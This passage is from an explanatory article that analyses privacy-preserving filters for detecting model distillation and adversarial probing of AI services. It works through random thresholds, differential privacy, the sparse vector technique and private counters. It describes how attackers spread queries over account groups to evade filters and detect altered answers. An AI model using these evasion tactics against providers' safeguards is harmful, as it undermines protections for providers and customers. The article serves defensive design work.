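Anthropic justifies monitoring by arguing that distilled models can acquire dangerous abilities, for example in biology or hacking, without the original model's safeguards. Monitoring also protects some customers directly, since relays often run on stolen payment cards and on access keys stolen from legitimate companies. 许 reports that Anthropic says it has given up meaningful revenue, on trillions of tokens, by turning distillers away. This is some evidence that Anthropic takes the problem seriously, though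 it would also gain if its competitors' models were worse.

The main privacy objection is that data gathered for one purpose becomes useful for others. Anthropic writes that AI providers will have a view of real-world threats that even governments lack, and that early insight into sensitive research could lead to policy or, in extreme cases, law enforcement. Some people will welcome that if it stops a weapons programme, but a scientist whose account was first examined because a relay had sold access to a distiller could end up in an intelligence assessment, even if their research was harmless and they had never copied a model.

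## Filter designs that would leak less, and what they give up

Blacklight leaks because a single earlier query is enough to cause a refusal. Debenedetti and colleagues left to future work an alternative in which the provider would pick a random number *T* and refuse a query only after *T* similar ones had arrived. Nobody appears to have tested this in a query filter, so the figures below for this design are calculations.

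### A secret random threshold

Suppose the provider draws *T* from the whole numbers 1 to *R* with equal probability, and a snooper sends the same picture again and again. The filter refuses copy *T* + 1 if nobody else has sent the picture, or copy *T* if one other customer has. With *R* = 4, the possibilities are as follows.

| Secret threshold | Copy refused if nobody else sent the picture | Copy refused if one other customer did |
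|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2nd | 1st |
| 2 | 3rd | 2nd |
| 3 | 4th | 3rd |
| 4 | 5th | 4th |

A refusal at the second, third or fourth copy is equally likely in both cases, so the snooper learns nothing from it. Only a refusal at the first or fifth copy distinguishes the two cases. The snooper's advantage (the true positive rate minus the false positive rate) is therefore 1/*R*. With *R* = 50 it is 2%, compared with 100% in the test of Blacklight.

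The filter would now answer *T* similar queries before refusing one, and *T* averages 25.5 when *R* is 50. An attacker who needs 1,000 answers could get them from about 40 groups of similar queries, as long as the groups don't match one another. Against Blacklight, the attacker would need 1,000 queries that all look unrelated. Honest customers would benefit, because the second person to upload a popular picture would be refused only 2% of the time.

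The 2% is an average, and some customers get no protection. If the filter refuses the snooper's first copy of a picture, somebody else must have already sent that picture, barring an accidental match.

Leakage also depends heavily on how often the provider draws a new threshold. If one threshold applies to the whole store, the snooper can discover it by resending an unrelated picture until the filter refuses it, and can then test the target with near certainty. Drawing a new threshold for every query leaks less, but the protection is still weak. The filter again answers 25.5 similar queries on average, but the snooper can send 50 copies and count the answers. Another customer's query lowers the expected count by one, while the count varies by about three by chance, which gives the snooper an advantage of about 14%.

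The best option is a separate threshold for each group of similar queries. But a snooper could make altered copies of the target that match it without matching each other, so each copy would start a new group. If another customer had sent the target, the filter would have a 2% chance of refusing each copy and a 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87% chance of refusing at least one of 100 copies. Raising *R* to 1,000 would cut the latter to about 10%, but the filter would then answer 500 similar queries on average.

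Harnik and colleagues proposed a random threshold for the older leak in cloud storage. It uses more bandwidth, since customers upload files that the server already has. In a query filter, a random threshold gives attackers extra answers.

### What a guarantee would mean

Differential privacy offers a way to limit the leak for every customer, including the unlucky ones. Dwork, Naor and colleagues (2010), in *Differential Privacy Under Continual Observation*, define it for any randomised process that takes in a set of records. Applied to a filter's decision, the rule is

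Pr[refuse, given store *D*] ≤ *e*^*ε* × Pr[refuse, given store *D′*],

where *D* and *D′* are any two query stores that differ in one query. The same must hold for the probability of an answer. The number *ε* sets the strength of the guarantee. At *ε* = 0.1, one person's query can change the probability of a refusal by a factor of at most 1.11, and at *ε* = 1 by at most 2.72. Dwork and colleagues call the choice of *ε* a social question and give 0.01, 0.1 and the natural logarithms of 2 and 3 (about 0.7 and 1.1) as examples.

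The rival company in the earlier example has a shortlist of 20 photographs and knows that one of them went to an image-labelling service. Before any test, each photograph has a 5% chance of being the one that was sent. If the service refuses a photograph, that chance rises to at most 5.5% when *ε* is 0.1 and 12.5% when *ε* is 1. Against Blacklight, with a false-match rate of 0.3%, it rose to about 95%.

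Under this definition, an outcome that is impossible with one store must be impossible with every store, because multiplying zero by any factor still gives zero. The uniform random threshold breaks this rule for every finite *ε*, because the filter can refuse a first copy only if somebody else has sent the picture. A filter that satisfies the definition and refuses any queries must occasionally refuse one that matches nothing, so honest customers would lose some answers at random to protect other customers' privacy.

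### How many similar queries must get through

Suppose the filter refuses a query that matches nothing with probability *α*. One earlier match can raise this to at most *e*^*ε* × *α*, a second match can multiply it by *e*^*ε* again, and so on. After *m* matches, the probability of refusal can be no higher than *e*^(*mε*) × *α*. If the provider wants this to reach *β*, then

*m* ≥ ln(*β*/*α*) / *ε*.

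This limit follows from the definition alone, so it applies to any filter design. The table gives the smallest *m* that the formula allows when the provider wants to refuse an attack query 90% of the time.

| Share of unmatched queries refused | *ε* = 0.1 | *ε* = 0.5 | *ε* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 45.0 | 9.0 | 4.5 |
| 0.1% | 68.0 | 13.6 | 6.8 |
| 0.01% | 91.0 | 18.2 | 9.1 |

If *α* is 0.1%, the filter therefore needs about 68 similar queries at *ε* = 0.1, or 7 at *ε* = 1. The next table shows the fastest rise the definition permits for a single decision at *ε* = 1.

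| Earlier matches | Highest permitted chance of refusal |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.3% |
| 2 | 0.7% |
| 3 | 2.0% |
| 4 | 5.5% |
| 5 | 14.8% |
| 6 | 40.3% |
| 7 | 78.1% |
| 8 | 91.9% |

It takes eight matches here to pass 90%, one more than the formula suggests, because there is also a limit on how fast the chance of an answer can fall.

A filter that refuses after one match can't give a useful privacy guarantee. To refuse 90% of single matches and only 0.1% of unmatched queries, it would need an *ε* of at least 6.8, which lets one customer's query make a refusal 900 times as likely. With *ε* = 1 and the same 0.1% rate for unmatched queries, it could refuse at most 0.27% of single matches.

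The filter could still detect an attack of 1,000 similar queries, because 68 is only 7% of that total. The guarantee hides any single query but not a large group of similar ones. The filter would fail to stop short attacks, such as one that copies a digit classifier with 100 queries. It might also miss a distillation campaign, which is far longer, because the queries may not resemble one another closely enough for the filter to count them together.

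### Every probe draws on the same budget

These limits apply to one decision, but a snooper can ask for many. Dwork and colleagues give the basic rule that a process with guarantee *ε*₁ followed by one with guarantee *ε*₂ has a combined guarantee of, at worst, *ε*₁ + *ε*₂. Privacy researchers speak of a budget that each output partly uses up. Fifty probes of one photograph, each at *ε* = 0.1, use up 5, which in the worst case could raise the rival company's certainty from 5% to 89%.

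Ten accounts that send five probes each use as much of the budget as one account that sends 50, because all the responses depend on the same store. The provider therefore can't give each account its own allowance, for the same reason that per-account detectors fail. It has to set a limit for each stored query and stop using that query once its budget is used up.

This can stop the filter from recognising attacks. Suppose each stored query has a total budget of 1, and every decision it affects uses 0.1 of that. The provider has to delete the query after ten similar ones arrive, so the store never holds more than ten similar queries, but the filter needs about 68 to recognise an attack. Using less of the budget per decision doesn't help, because the number of similar queries the filter needs rises in proportion to the number the store can hold. As long as the provider adds up the amounts used,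 the total budget must be at least 6.8, which is no better than refusing after one match.

The guarantee also has to cover everything a customer can observe. Debenedetti and colleagues studied a model trained under differential privacy whose privacy calculation left out the software that removed near-duplicates from the training data. When the theoretical *ε* was 1, the whole system's true *ε* was at least 7.5. Similarly, if a query filter took noticeably longer to answer whenever it found a match, the delay could reveal the match even if the filter had a careful rule for refusals.

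### Paying only for refusals

The sparse vector technique, which dates from 2009, solves part of the budget problem. *The Sparse Vector Technique, Revisited* (Kaplan, Mansour and Stemmer, 2020) describes the original version, which takes a series of questions about how many records fit some description and reports only whether each count is above a threshold. For a filter, the count would be the number of earlier queries that resemble the new one.

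The technique adds random noise to the threshold once and fresh noise to every count. The noise comes from a Laplace distribution centered at zero, whose scale sets the typical size of the noise and is 2/*ε* for the threshold and 4/*ε* for each count. The filter answers each query while the noisy count stays below the noisy threshold. The first time the noisy count reaches the noisy threshold, the filter refuses the query and the procedure stops.

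The total privacy loss is *ε*, however many queries the filter answers before that refusal, because all the decisions share one noisy threshold. Another customer's query can raise each count by at most one, and raising the threshold by one would then give the same run of answers. The noise makes the two thresholds almost equally likely, which hides that query's effect on the whole run. A snooper could therefore probe a million pictures that nobody else had sent without using more of the privacy budget.

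Suppose a service receives a million innocent queries a day and its operator wants only about one of them refused at random. At *ε* = 1, the threshold would have to be about 54, and a query would have a 90% chance of refusal only after about 61 similar ones. At *ε* = 0.1, that would take about 610 similar queries. These figures are calculated from the size of the noise and assume that unrelated pictures never match by accident. They show how much a working method can need beyond the theoretical minimum.

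Blacklight stops an attack by refusing nearly every query in it, but with the sparse vector technique, each refusal after the first further weakens privacy. Several later versions of the technique were meant to avoid this loss. *On the Privacy Properties of Variants on the Sparse Vector Technique* (Chen and Machanavajjhala, 2015) proves that these versions do not satisfy differential privacy for any finite *ε* and identifies the error in the earlier proofs.

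Kaplan and colleagues found a valid improvement. When a count passes the threshold, their method deletes the records that contributed to it and continues. The privacy loss then depends on how many refusals any one record contributes to, not on the total number of refusals. They designed the method for problems such as finding items that many users hold at the same time, not for query filters.

In a filter, the deletions would help the attacker, because each refusal would clear the attack's own queries from the store and about 60 more would pass before the next refusal. The filter would refuse fewer than 2% of the attack queries, whereas Blacklight refused about 97% in several of the attacks it was tested against. The provider could keep each record until it had contributed to *k* refusals, but this would weaken the privacy guarantee by a factor of roughly √*k*. With *k* = 30, the filter would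 refuse about half of the attack queries, and the guarantee would be about five and a half times weaker.

Alternatively, the provider could block every near-copy of the first refused query until the store is next cleared. That would stop the attack much more effectively, but the refused query would then determine many later responses, so the guarantee would no longer cover the person who sent it. That person is probably the attacker, but would occasionally be someone uploading a popular photograph that dozens of other customers had already uploaded.

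### Counting crowds

A provider that wants to detect a campaign without refusing queries immediately can use a private counter. Dwork and colleagues, and Chan, Shi and Song (2010), introduced methods for publishing a running total at every moment while hiding whether any single event occurred. Adding separate noise to each total would make the totals useless, because one query affects every later total, and over a million time steps the noise would have to be on the scale of a million.

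The standard solution, the binary tree mechanism, adds noise to counts for blocks of time. Over eight hours, the provider keeps a noisy count for each hour, each pair of hours, each half and the whole period. The total after seven hours is the sum of three blocks: hours 1 to 4, hours 5 and 6, and hour 7. A query sent in hour 3 affects only four blocks, so each count needs noise of scale 4/*ε*. For about a million time steps, each query affects 21 blocks. At *ε* = 1, the typical error in the total is about 90, rising to about 130 for the totals that combine the most blocks. *The Binary Tree Mechanism is Optimal for Differentially Private Continual Counting* (2026) proves that no method with this strict form of privacy can have error that grows more slowly.

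Errors of that size would ruin a filter that looks for 50 similar pictures, but they are tiny compared with Alibaba's peak of 3 million exchanges in a day. If the provider counted all requests for competition mathematics, ordinary changes in demand would obscure a campaign far more than the privacy noise would. But the counter would raise an alarm without identifying any accounts. To find the accounts, the provider would have to examine individual records, and the counter's privacy guarantee doesn't cover that search.

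Dwork and colleagues also designed their counter so that someone who seizes its memory once, for example with a subpoena, can learn very little about any single event. One of their aims was to resist pressure to use data for purposes other than the original one. The risk of such reuse is also the main objection to the records that AI companies now keep. A counter that stays private through *n* seizures must have an error of at least about √*n*.

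These protections apply to single events, so a customer who uploads 30 versions of the same contract gets a guarantee 30 times weaker. Dwork and colleagues distinguish this event-level privacy from user-level privacy, which hides everything one person has sent. A cross-user filter with user-level privacy could not detect an attack from a single account. By the same formula, it could detect only attacks spread over at least about 68 accounts at *ε* = 0.1, or 7 at *ε* = 1.

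That may not be a serious drawback, because a per-account detector can watch single accounts without leaking anything to other users. A detector that needs 50 earlier queries would catch an attack of 1,000 similar queries if the attacker used fewer than about 20 accounts. At *ε* = 1, this detector and the pooled filter together could in principle catch the attack regardless of how many accounts it used. At *ε* = 0.1, an attacker with 40 accounts would escape both. A real pooled filter would also need more accounts than the theoretical minimum, so the gap between the two could be wider.

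No published query filter appears to use the sparse vector technique or a private counter. Debenedetti and colleagues list enforcing differential privacy in systems with filters and anomaly detectors as an open question.

### Changing the response or the records

A provider can also keep the matching rule and change what happens after a match, what data it stores, or which users it admits. The table compares six such measures. Its entries are inferred from how each measure works, because no experiment appears to have compared them.

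| Measure | Privacy cost it reduces | New cost and who bears it |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed bans | Leaks between customers, slightly | The provider, because attackers collect more answers |
| Flags that only staff see | Leaks between customers, almost entirely | Flagged customers, whose queries staff may read |
| Silently altered answers | Leaks between customers, if nobody notices the change | Honest customers who rely on a wrong answer |
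| Short retention | What the provider holds and how far back a snooper can look | The provider, which misses slow attacks |
| Salted hashes | What a thief or an employee can read in the store | Wrongly refused customers, because reviewers can't see what matched |
| Identity checks | The need to compare strangers' queries | Every customer, through the documents they hand over |

A delayed ban hides which of an account's queries caused it, but a snooper can use a new account for each test. To check 20 photographs, the snooper would send each one from a different new account and wait to see which accounts close. The phone confirmations would cost $5.20 at the University of Cambridge's average US price. The delay also helps large campaigns, because one extra day at Alibaba's peak rate would let a campaign collect another 3 million answers.

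Flags that go only to staff can still leak a little information if staff close accounts in a predictable way, since owners can see when their accounts are closed. Sending flags only to staff works better against distillation than against adversarial probing, because a distillation campaign that runs for weeks leaves time for a person to review it, while a probing attack of 1,000 queries could be over in minutes.

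The NSA, CISA and the FBI recommend that AI companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, so that the copied data is less useful. They also report that distillers run quality checks to detect such countermeasures. A snooper could do the same by sending queries with known answers. If an image classifier labels an obvious photograph of a house as a toaster, the wrong label is as revealing as a refusal. A small change in a language model's essay would be much harder to spot, because the model's answers vary anyway.

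Altering answers is the most troubling measure for innocent customers because they may act on a subtly wrong answer, whereas they could rephrase or complain after a refusal. If the filter wrongly flagged 0.1% of a million innocent queries a day, 1,000 queries a day could get worse answers without the customers knowing. The provider could limit the damage by altering only features that matter for training and not for use, such as the wording of the model's reasoning, but it would have to show that the final answers stayed correct.

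Short retention and salted hashes mainly protect customers from the provider, or from someone who breaks into its systems. Clearing the store every hour instead of every day reduces what a snooper can learn from one test, but a snooper who tests every hour loses little. Salts don't hinder snoopers because the service hashes their queries with the same salt. Giving each account its own salt would turn the filter into a per-account detector, which could only compare queries within an account.

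Of the six designs, only identity checks could make pooling unnecessary. However, the agents who recruit real people to pass Anthropic's checks would defeat identity checks here too, because each recruit is a different person. The checks would also exclude customers without suitable documents, and customers with good reasons to stay anonymous would have to trust the provider with their names.
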